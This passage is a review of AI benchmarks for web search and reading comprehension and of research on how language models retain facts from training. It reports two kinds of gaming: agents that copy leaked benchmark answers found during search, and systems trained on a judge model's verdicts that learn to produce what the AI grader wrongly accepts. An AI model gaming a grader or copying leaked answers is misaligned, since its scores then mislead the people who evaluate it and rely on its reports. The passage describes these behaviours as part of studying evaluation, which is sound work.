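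Tests of this kind go back to 1999, when TREC, a series of annual contests run by a US government institute, began asking systems to find answers to factual questions in a large collection of news articles. Natural Questions (2019) used questions people had typed into Google. In its open-domain version, a system has to search all of Wikipedia for the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *BrowseComp-Plus* that most questions in Natural Questions need only one fact, so a single good search is often enough. BEIR (2021) brought together 18 retrieval tests on different subjects, and word matching beat many vector methods on subjects those methods hadn't been trained on.

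### Questions written backwards

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) has 1,266 questions that usually take many searches to answer. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the question writers started with the answer, such as a person, place or thing, and chose several properties that together would identify it. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father had been a law enforcement officer for more than thirty years.

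Someone who starts from the clues may have to go through dozens of forgotten series, because no page lists actors by their fathers' careers. Checking the cast biographies of a suspected series takes only a few minutes. The answer is a short name, so it is also easy to mark. The question writer knows that the answer fits all the clues but can't be sure that nothing else does, which is a weakness of the method.

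The writers kept a question only if another person couldn't answer it within ten minutes and if ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research failed on it. At launch, most systems OpenAI tried scored below 10%. The best scored about 50%, using specialised methods and a lot of computing power for each question.

Allabadi and colleagues tried 60 of the questions on a free program that sent one query to a search engine and read the top result. It got none right, and commercial systems from Anthropic and Google did no better. The researchers then changed the program to split each question into smaller ones and use what it found to decide what to search for next. The new version got six right. The sample is small (a system that would get 5% right in the long run has about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero on 60 questions), but the result suggests that persistent searching helps on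 BrowseComp.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev keeps a ranking of BrowseComp results, most of which come from the developers themselves.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | OpenAI's best system | About 50% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several copies working together | 93.3% |
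| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four copies working together | 92.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives the last figure, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A test by OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, provides some outside support for scores this high. OpenRouter ran Claude Opus 5 with a commercial search service in August 2026 and got 89.0%, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. Strong results also no longer require a very large closed model. Steel.dev lists 84.0% for AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download.

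BrowseComp is now close to saturation. The top five systems in Steel.dev's ranking are within two points of one another, and with 1,266 questions, chance can move a score of 90% by about 1.7 points in either direction. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi lists nine benchmarks from the launch graphs, and BrowseComp isn't one of them.

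People do much worse. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers recruited people to answer BrowseComp questions using only web search, and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%. Machines were ahead of that from the start, but the comparison puts people at a disadvantage, because the question writers had thrown out every question that another person could answer quickly. The result is good evidence that machines are better at long, tedious searches, but it doesn't show that people understand the pages less well once they have found them.

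### Separating the search from the reader

A BrowseComp score depends on the language model, the search engine and what is on the web that day. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to separate these influences. It uses 830 of the original questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, so researchers can vary either the search method or the model while keeping the other fixed.

To find the evidence, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the passages that supported each clue and looking for replacements where the evidence fell short. Each question had about six evidence documents on average. To make the search difficult, the researchers had another model split each question into about seven simpler queries, then added pages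 that Google returned for them.

Each model was tested with two search methods, word matching (BM25) and a vector method. Two models also received all the evidence documents directly, which is equivalent to a perfect search.

| Model | Word matching | Vectors | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

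Searching was the harder part for the two weaker models. GPT-4.1 could answer 93.5% of the questions from the right documents but only 35.4% when it had to find them. It was 10 points ahead of Qwen3-32B when both had the right documents and 25 points ahead when both had to use vector search. Qwen3-32B made less than one search per question on average, so it must have answered some questions without searching.

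The quality of the queries also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as the query, the top 100 results from word matching included only 4.7% of the evidence. GPT-5 used the same word matching but wrote its own queries, about 23 per question. Each query returned five results, so GPT-5 saw at most about 116 documents, but these included 61.7% of the evidence. With vector search, the figures were 47.7% for the full question and 79.0% for GPT-5's queries. A model that can guess which words a useful page will contain can therefore make up for much of the weakness of a simple search method.

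Searching for longer doesn't guarantee success. *OpenResearcher* (2026) examined more than 97,000 research sessions and found that failed ones averaged 71.7 searches and other tool calls, compared with 38.4 for successful ones. It attributes the difference to searches in the wrong direction. Part of the difference must also be because harder questions take longer and a session ends once the model settles on an answer.

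A fixed collection makes experiments repeatable, but it changes the test. Chen and colleagues dropped more than a third of BrowseComp's questions, mostly because o3 or the students couldn't assemble the evidence, so the remaining questions may be easier. The collection is also much smaller than the web. When they enlarged it nearly a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with vector search but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with word matching. They suggest that word matching can better estimate how rare each word is in a larger collection. They didn't repeat this experiment with a strong model such as GPT-5.

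Newer document collections come closer to the scale of the web. *CORE* (2026) uses one of 6 million Wikipedia articles and another of 553 million web documents. Researchers are also trying other ways to search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the model searches the raw files with ordinary command-line tools instead of a search index.

### Knowing the answer before searching

A model can also answer a BrowseComp question from its parametric knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp questions without search tools. They solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. This rule is generous, because a model with a 14% chance of being right on each attempt would solve a question about 45% of the time if the attempts were independent. But a model is unlikely to guess an obscure name by luck, so the models'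 parameters must have held useful information about many of the answers.

The researchers then tested searches that couldn't succeed, by removing every evidence document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and leaving only the distracting ones. The models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that models search mainly to confirm an initial guess, and go wrong when they find no confirmation.

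The drop alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful researcher who found no support for a guess might well abandon it, and the scoring counts that as a failure even when the guess was right. The researchers' other observations are more worrying. After a search returned a document with evidence, the four models they examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. More than half of the models' queries depended on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in anything they had retrieved.

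Starting from a guess is reasonable, since anyone looking for the television series would begin by thinking of possible titles. Because models can do this too, a BrowseComp score combines how much a model knows with how well it can find what it doesn't know.

To measure searching more directly, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. One asks for a software product with a security flaw (the answer is WorkTime). The clues are that its name relates to labour, that the World Health Organization once published a report on the same subject, and that its Canadian developer's name includes a word for a nesting bird.

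Without search tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions and between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp, with individual models dropping 14 to 36 points. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder. The most likely explanation for the drop is that knowledge from training had contributed a good deal to the BrowseComp scores.

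The new scores probably understate what the same models could do with better software. The researchers used one simple set-up for every model, without methods for summarising earlier work in long sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.0% on BrowseComp in this set-up, compared with the 85.9% that Google reported. The models also date from before the summer of 2026, and later ones may search better. Any advantage the questions have will fade as newer models train on text from the same months.

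### Answers on the open web

A search can also turn up the test's own answers. People post benchmark questions in data repositories, on exam-preparation sites and in forums, and a system that finds such a page can copy the answer. This contamination happens during the search, so a model can benefit from it even if the question was not in its training data.

For BrowseComp, the known effect of leaks on top scores is small. After Anthropic had checked Claude Opus 4.6's answers for leaks, an improved check found three more leaked answers in the model's best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The new check also found 11 leaked answers in a multi-agent run. When Anthropic blocked the pages containing the leaks and reran those questions, the system still got 8 of the 11 right, so it didn't always need the leak. But the first check had missed all of these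 cases, and the second may have missed others.

Leaks are much more common on older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a large collection of medical exam questions, the system they tested retrieved a page containing both the question and its answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another exam set, MedQA.

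Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The 4% figure comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It seems to be the difference between the system's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious link appeared in the search results. Those questions may differ in difficulty from the full set. The system found an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, and those answers could have added at most two points to its overall score.

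Private or newly written questions reduce the problem, and so does a fixed collection of documents like the one in BrowseComp-Plus. Blocking known pages takes less work, but someone has to find them first.

### Questions about scientific papers

The answer to a scientific question can be hard to find even when one paper contains it, because it may be in the middle of a paper about something else. LitQA2 has 248 multiple-choice questions about the research literature. PaperQA2, a system from the same team, searches for papers, follows their citations, ranks the passages it finds and summarises each one in relation to the question before answering.

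In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and Laurent (2024) report that PaperQA2 matched or exceeded experts at finding information in the scientific literature, summarising it and detecting contradictions between papers. The experts had full access to the internet and as much time as they wanted, which makes the comparison fairer than the one with LongBench v2's hurried reviewers. PaperQA2 also wrote summaries of scientific topics that were more accurate than the existing Wikipedia articles.

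*Aviary* (2024), a later paper on PaperQA2, describes the system's precision on LitQA2 as superhuman and its accuracy as human-level. Precision is the share of attempted questions that a system gets right, and accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right. A system that attempts 75 of 100 questions and gets 60 right has a precision of 80% and an accuracy of 60%. PaperQA2 was therefore better than the experts at avoiding wrong answers, but it didn't answer more questions correctly.

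Skarlinski and colleagues used LitQA2 to guide PaperQA2's design, so the system may suit these questions better than others. *Aviary* addresses this by holding out 49 of the questions as a test set, but each question is then worth about two percentage points, so the set can't measure modest differences. *Aviary* also had its systems search a local collection of papers that earlier PaperQA2 runs had found, which is much easier than searching the whole literature.

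*OpenScholar* (2024) tests something closer to writing a literature review. Its benchmark, ScholarQABench, has about 2,200 questions written by experts in several sciences, and many call for an explanation that draws on several papers. The OpenScholar system retrieves passages from a store of scientific papers, drafts an answer with citations, criticises the draft, and then uses that criticism to search again and revise. Such answers cannot be marked with a multiple-choice key, so the benchmark combines automatic measures with human judgements.

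Chen and colleagues measured citation quality on BrowseComp-Plus, counting a citation as correct if it pointed to one of the evidence documents that the students had verified. With vector search, 91.8% of o3's citations were correct, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5, 58.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 20.0% for Qwen3-32B. o3 may have had an advantage, because it had found much of the benchmark's evidence, and citations to good pages outside the verified set counted as wrong. GPT-5 cited only 62.3% of the evidence documents, and o3 cited 56.2%.

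### Reports and the models that grade them

Many people now use these systems to write multi-page reports, which have no single right answer. Mind2Web 2 (2025) has 130 tasks that require a system to browse unfamiliar websites for a long time and produce a structured answer with citations. Checking every claim against its source would take people many hours, so Mind2Web 2 uses another AI system to judge the answers.

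BrowseComp also uses a model to grade answers, but that model only has to decide whether a short answer matches the answer key. A model that grades reports has to read the cited pages and decide whether they support each claim, so its own reading ability is also being tested. If it makes the same mistakes as the system that wrote the report, it may approve them.

To see how a judge's errors affect a score, let t be the share of a report's claims that their sources really support. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the supported claims and a share b of the unsupported ones. The report's measured score is then

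ta + (1 − t)b

If a judge accepts 95% of supported claims (a = 0.95) and 20% of unsupported ones (b = 0.2), a report with 80% of its claims supported scores 80%, and one with 60% supported scores 65%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the ranking is still correct. The ranking becomes unreliable when b is higher for one system than for another, for instance because that system writes more persuasively or in a style like the judge's own.

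Developers can make this problem worse by training a system on a judge's verdicts, since the system may learn to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The blogger thezvi had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one person's opinion, but it describes the failure one would expect from such training.

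Researchers can limit the risk by checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand. Wang and colleagues did so for the model they used to detect leaked answers. On one set of exam questions, it found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. It missed the rest even though deciding whether a retrieved page gave away a known answer was a fairly simple task. Deciding whether a dozen papers support a report's conclusion is much harder. Spotting omissions is harder still, because the judge has to know which important paper the report should have mentioned. Scores on these tests don't measure how accurate such assistants are in everyday use.

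### Who sets the question

A system tested on BrowseComp chooses what to read from the whole web and decides when it has read enough. This gives it much more independence than a SQuAD system, which had only a single paragraph to read. In 2019, Marcus and Davis wrote that they hoped for machine readers that would combine information from several documents instead of repeating underlined passages. Systems that score above 90% on BrowseComp now do much of this for questions with short factual answers.

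These questions still require little modelling, because a system can check separately whether one actor was born in Tennessee and whether another's father was in law enforcement, without following how anything changes over time. A system that answers them correctly could still fail to work out why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket.

The system also chooses only its sources. A person has decided that the television series is worth finding, and the system stops once it has a title. BrowseComp doesn't test whether the system retains anything from the hundreds of pages it may have read, or whether it found something more interesting along the way.

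*LiveBrowseComp* could be adapted to test whether a system learns unprompted. Its questions depend on facts less than 90 days old, and models score below 2% on them without searching. Researchers could let a system choose what to read for three months, without giving it any questions, and then test it offline to see whether it scored above 2%. The facts would need to be less obscure than those in the current questions, since even a well-read person would have no reason to know about WorkTime.

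## Experiments on keeping what has been read

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected machines to keep what they read and use it later, which BrowseComp doesn't test. To test for lasting knowledge, researchers train a model on some documents and then ask it questions without access to them, as in a closed-book exam.

### Training as a kind of reading

Etzioni's formula, R(C) + B → B′, describes language model training fairly well if C is the training text and R is the adjustment of the weights. Nobody labels the facts or marks the sentences that matter, so training looks like machine reading in the 2006 sense. A person could inspect and delete any one of NELL's triples, whereas a language model's facts are spread through its weights.

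Language models need far more text than people do to learn. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, compare a 13-year-old, who has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, with open language models trained on 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager also learns by looking and doing. They also say that a model has to be trained on a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it. By contrast, many people who read *Farmer Boy* once could say a week later what Almanzo found.

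Training also ends on a fixed date, and the model does not select what it reads. The quantity that drives learning, −log p for each word, is available whenever a model reads text. Choi (2026) points out in *Autolearn* that models in use discard it.

### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested whether models trained only to predict words had picked up the kind of facts stored in knowledge bases. They turned triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) into sentences with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. A model scored a point if it ranked the right word first. The facts in the test, called LAMA, came from Wikipedia, Wikidata (a public knowledge base), ConceptNet (a collection of common-sense statements) and SQuAD.

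For comparison, Petroni and colleagues ran a program that extracts triples from text. They gave it sentences that stated the test facts and counted its answer as correct even if it had attached the fact to the wrong person. BERT-large, the best of the language models, received no such sentences.

| Facts | Always giving the commonest answer | Extraction program | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and dates of birth, places of death | 4.4% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
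| 41 Wikidata relations | 22.0% | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| Those with a single answer in each direction, such as capitals | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| Common sense | 4.8% | Not tested | 19.2% |

BERT-large did about as well as a program that had the answers in front of it, which was surprising in 2019. But on the Wikidata relations it beat always giving the most common answer by only about ten points, and it got just 1.4% of birth dates right. Its mistakes suggest that it was often guessing from associations. It completed "Hamburg Airport is named after" with "Hess", and it rated Rome as likely as Florence, the correct answer, to be the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, a sensible guess from an Italian name. Petroni and colleagues warn that even its correct answers may come from words that often occur together.

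LAMA could also miss things a model had learned. It used one wording for each relation, so Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a ___ by profession", which is less clear than "Obama worked as a ___". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) objects that several words may be right, since birds have both legs and eyes. BERT-large's first choice for "Birds have" was "wings", but the answer key had "feathers".

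A model trained on Wikipedia and books did better on common sense than on births and deaths. Ordinary text must therefore contain more common sense than Lenat supposed, since he believed that nobody writes down what everyone knows. However, "Ravens can fly" is much easier than his example of half a table.

### How often a fact has to appear

To measure the effect of repetition, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each test question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, across several sets of questions and in models with up to 176 billion parameters. The paper reports causal as well as correlational evidence, which matters because famous facts might be easier for other reasons.

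It also estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on rarely mentioned facts, and found that retrieving documents at question time reduced the problem. The estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, and later methods have taught rare facts to quite small models. But models still lose or distort rare facts, and the usual tests hide this, as the review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes. For example, if nine questions in ten concern common facts, a model that gets 95% of those right but only 20% of the rest still scores 87.5% overall.

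A model trained on the web is therefore a macro-reader, much as TextRunner was. It learns best what many documents repeat.

### Invented people

When a model answers a question about a real person, it is hard to know whether it learned the answer from a biography or from a page that asked the same question. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

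When trained on one biography per person, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Making the model larger and running it over the text 1,350 times didn't help. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the score rose to 96.6%. Five versions that differed only in wording gave 41%, and five that differed only in sentence order gave 70%.

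Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where the models stored the facts. In models trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict Anya's employer from the vectors after her name. It succeeded only at the word just before the employer, after the model had processed her birthday, birthplace, university and subject. The model had in effect learned that someone with that birthday and education works at Meta, and couldn't link "Anya" to "Meta" directly. In models trained on five varied biographies, a probe could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

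The models also did better on people with only one biography when other people in the training data had varied biographies. When the main training included questions about half of the people from the start, models answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. Real training collections contain many varied biographies and questions, so a large model should do better than these small models did on facts that appear in only one form in its training data. The small models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained only on data about invented people.

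The textbooks in Feigenbaum's plan would usually state a fact once or twice, in one order, which is close to the condition that produced the 9.7% result.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording helps much less if every version gives the name and the description in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They gave 30 facts in 30 wordings each, always with the description before the name. GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For other facts, worded with the name first, the scores were 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse.

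The correct name was no more probable than a random one from the list. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, another family of models, and extra training facts about other people stated in both orders, but none of this helped.

The models could reverse a fact when it was in the context window, so the problem lies in how training stores it. A plausible explanation is that training on the sentence makes "Uriah" more probable after the description but doesn't change what the model predicts after "Uriah Hawthorne".

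Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them. Given a parent's name, it named the famous child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what data GPT-4 learned from, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. However, models without such training showed the same gap.

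Replies soon showed that the curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama then raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. The curse is therefore a serious fault in ordinary training, not a limit on what neural networks can learn. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more text won't fix it, because even the whole internet mentions most facts only rarely.

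### From 265 articles to a closed-book test

If models need to see facts worded in many ways, a program can write the extra versions. Yang and colleagues tried this with a method called EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens of text.

The researchers first gave GPT-4 an article and asked it to list the important people, places and ideas. They then gave it the article again with two or three items from the list and asked it to discuss how those items were related in the text. Each answer became a new document. This method produces a lot of text, because even a list of 30 items contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The resulting documents contained 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the articles.

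Yang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on the new documents for two passes, mixing in ordinary web text so that it wouldn't lose its general abilities. The exam had 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions. Since the model no longer had access to the article, they added the article's title and author to each question.

| Model | Closed book | With the text supplied |
|---|---|---|
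| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

A search supplied the Llama models with passages from the articles, and it found the right article for 99.6% of the questions. GPT-4 received the whole article. Training on the original articles made Llama slightly worse, and training on paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph did.

EntiGraph raised the closed-book score by 16.7 points, while supplying the text raised it by 20.9, so Yang and colleagues say that training gave 80% of the benefit of having the documents. That is impressive, but the comparison is with a low score, since Llama 3 8B got only 60% with the text supplied, while GPT-4 got 86%. Llama also learned from study material that a stronger model had written from the articles. Still, it could use the knowledge flexibly. When asked how American dentistry had changed, with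 no mention of any article, a version trained to follow instructions used what it had learned from a piece by David Plotz.

It may seem odd that restating a text can teach more than the text does. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model in which training teaches only the connections that a text states outright. From Poon and colleagues' two sentences about kale and calcium, a language model would not learn that kale helps prevent osteoporosis. EntiGraph picks two items, finds a chain between them and writes the connection down. After t generated documents, the share of all possible connections that the model has learned is roughly

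p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share stated in the source, and C is the further share that someone could deduce from it. The deducible connections fall into groups, where μ(k) is group k's fraction of the total and aₖ is the chance that one new document supplies a given connection in that group. With a single group and a = 0.01, the model would have half of the deducible connections after about 69 documents and 90% after about 229. The gains slow and stop at p + C, because rewriting cannot add a fact that the source neither states nor implies. The formula fits the measured scores closely, although a curve this flexible would fit many other steadily rising scores.

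### Models that write their own study material

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model generate its own strategies for studying each document, such as putting the events of a historical period on a timeline. The model then applied each strategy to produce training text. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on questions about companies' financial filings. Each method they compared, except simple repetition, used about four billion words of generated text.

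| Training | Wikipedia facts | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repeating the documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, better of two versions | 66.3% | 26.8% |
| No training, but text supplied with the question | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On single facts, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained one did with the text supplied. On the filings it fell well short, which Lin and colleagues attribute to questions that require reasoning. A company's profit margin, for example, is easier to work out with both figures in view than from memory. A larger model given the text scored 90.6% on single facts and 57.4% on the filings, so here too the small untrained model was not a very demanding baseline.

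Learning more documents interfered with what the model had learned from the first ones. The Wikipedia facts came from about 0.1% of its articles, and when the researchers added up to 16 times as many other articles, the score on the original questions dropped substantially. They largely solved this by raising the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights, and by mixing in much more ordinary training text. This let them extend the method to all six million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model recalled facts better than some models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a model doesn't need to be enormous to learn rare facts if they are restated often enough.

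*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that also trains a model to write better study material. The model gets a passage from SQuAD and writes several sets of implications. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set and give every copy a closed-book test on the passage. They then train the original model to write more like the set that produced the best result, and repeat the process with new passages.

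The model's accuracy on SQuAD questions, answered without the passage, rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and material it wrote itself worked better than material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. How useful a note is may depend on what the learner already knows, which would help explain the result. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that such a system could in principle change itself with any program, but that SEAL only writes training text and settings for a fixed update procedure designed by people.

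These systems decide how to study, and SEAL learns to do it better, but people still give them every document. In SEAL, people also supply the questions used to judge the model's notes, so the model learns to retain what such questions are likely to cover.

### Notes outside the model

A simpler way to keep information is to write it down, as many agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) do. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so new notes can't damage old knowledge. A person can also correct a false note by editing a line.

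One drawback of notes is that the system has to decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. A note saying that Almanzo found Mr. Thompson's wallet and returned it is accurate, but the system can't use it to explain why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket. Choi adds that retrieved text never becomes part of what the model has learned, and that retrieval does badly when an inference depends on several documents. The EntiGraph scores suggest that training and retrieval work well together, since the trained model gained another six points when it could also consult the articles.

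Benchmarks of agents' memory usually test whether earlier work improves later work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents office-style assignments in a series of levels. Later levels build on knowledge from earlier ones, including a particular user's preferences and a profession's conventions. People wrote and checked the 16,125 marking criteria. The paper concludes that continual learning remains a key challenge for current agents. An agent could do well on this benchmark just by keeping good notes, and it would learn only from assigned tasks.

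Measuring how much an agent's memory contributes also requires running the agent on the later assignments with its earlier experience erased. A capable model may do the tenth assignment well because it is easy. It also matters what "continual learning" refers to, since the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists separate benchmarks for keeping up with changing facts, for agents' memory, and for skills that agents develop over time.

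*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods as models were given new subjects and as facts went out of date, and found that none handled everything well. Methods that put lessons in the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, accumulated knowledge steadily but was poor at replacing outdated facts. Compressing old text saved space without making the model much better at learning new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use, which keeps adjusting the model's weights according to rewards, handled changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

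### Choosing what to study

Very few experiments let a system choose what to learn. The closest is Choi's Autolearn, in which a model picks out the passages that surprise it. For a passage of w tokens, the surprise is the average of −log p over the tokens:

S = −(1/w) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The model studies a passage if S is above 1.65 and otherwise moves on. Choi gave a 14-billion-parameter model 60 short passages on science. Twenty stated things it already knew, 20 reported discoveries made after its training, and 20 were plausible falsehoods he had designed to resemble discoveries. S averaged 1.25 for the familiar passages, which corresponds to a typical probability of 29% for each token. For the rest, it averaged about 2.2, which corresponds to 11%. The model flagged all 40 unfamiliar passages and none of the familiar ones.

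Surprise didn't separate discoveries from falsehoods, so the model next wrote questions and answers about each passage and checked them against its existing knowledge. It was supposed to train only on the answers that passed, and more strongly on passages that passed more checks. But the checks barely separated true passages from false ones. Fourteen of the 20 true passages passed every check, as did 13 of the 19 false ones that Choi could test, and every passage, true or false, supplied some training material. Etzioni saw the same weakness in a program that accepts the claim that Al Gore invented the Internet. Here, though, the falsehoods did little measurable harm, and in the gentlest training run the model's score on questions about the false passages stayed at 42.1%.

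Choi measured learning by asking the model 21 questions about the discoveries, 50 times each. The model answered correctly 26.9% of the time before training and 31.1% afterwards. A copy trained on the raw text of the same 40 passages reached 29.3%. The largest gain was on a question about graphene, which rose from 6% to 54% in a version without the adjustment for passed checks and to 48% with the full method. The paper lists five significant improvements, mixing results from the two versions, and reports significant forgetting on three questions.

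The experiment has a useful control for how the model studied, since the comparison copy trained on the same passages in their original form, but it has none for the choice of passages. That would require another copy that studied a random 40 of the 60 in the same question-and-answer form, and perhaps one that studied 40 chosen by a person. Choi argues that selection helps because familiar material would dilute the new, but his evidence is a comparison of his results with other people's experiments. Since only a third of the 60 passages were familiar, random selection would have included about 27 of the 40 unfamiliar ones anyway.

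After training, four of the 20 discoveries were no longer surprising enough to flag, so the model would skip them next time. This resembles a reader's judgement. NELL had no such rule and kept searching for countries. But surprise is a crude guide to what is worth knowing, because a page of random phone numbers would score very high.

ALAS, a system from 2025, has a wider choice of texts. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), it draws up a curriculum for a subject, searches the web for current information, turns what it finds into questions and answers, fine-tunes itself on them, and revises the curriculum based on its test results. A person still names the subject, but ALAS finds its own texts within it, which brings it closer than Autolearn to the machine that educates itself in Darrach's article.

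There seems to be no published experiment that gives a system a large library and no subject, lets it decide what to read and keep, and compares the result with random reading. Such an experiment would need a test that covered the whole library, written before the system chose anything, and the same amount of training for each copy of the system. Recording the choices as well as the scores would be useful. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models left to direct their own learning choose different goals from people, so a system might read a lot on its own and still not learn what its owners would want it to know.

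## Studies of reading systems in everyday and scientific use

People now ask language models to read for them, including the news and scientific papers. In August and September 2026, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries. According to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), half of them used generative AI at least once a week, and 8% used it for news. Of those who used it for news, 46% wanted the latest news, 38% wanted a summary of a story, and 72% trusted the answers.

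Studies of everyday and scientific use can find errors that benchmarks miss, because ordinary questions often need an answer of several paragraphs that no answer key covers. These studies are much less useful for explaining the errors. A commercial assistant combines a language model with a search service and hidden instructions, so an outsider who sees a wrong answer often can't tell which part failed. The assistant's maker can also change any of these parts without notice.

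### Four assistants and 271 journalists

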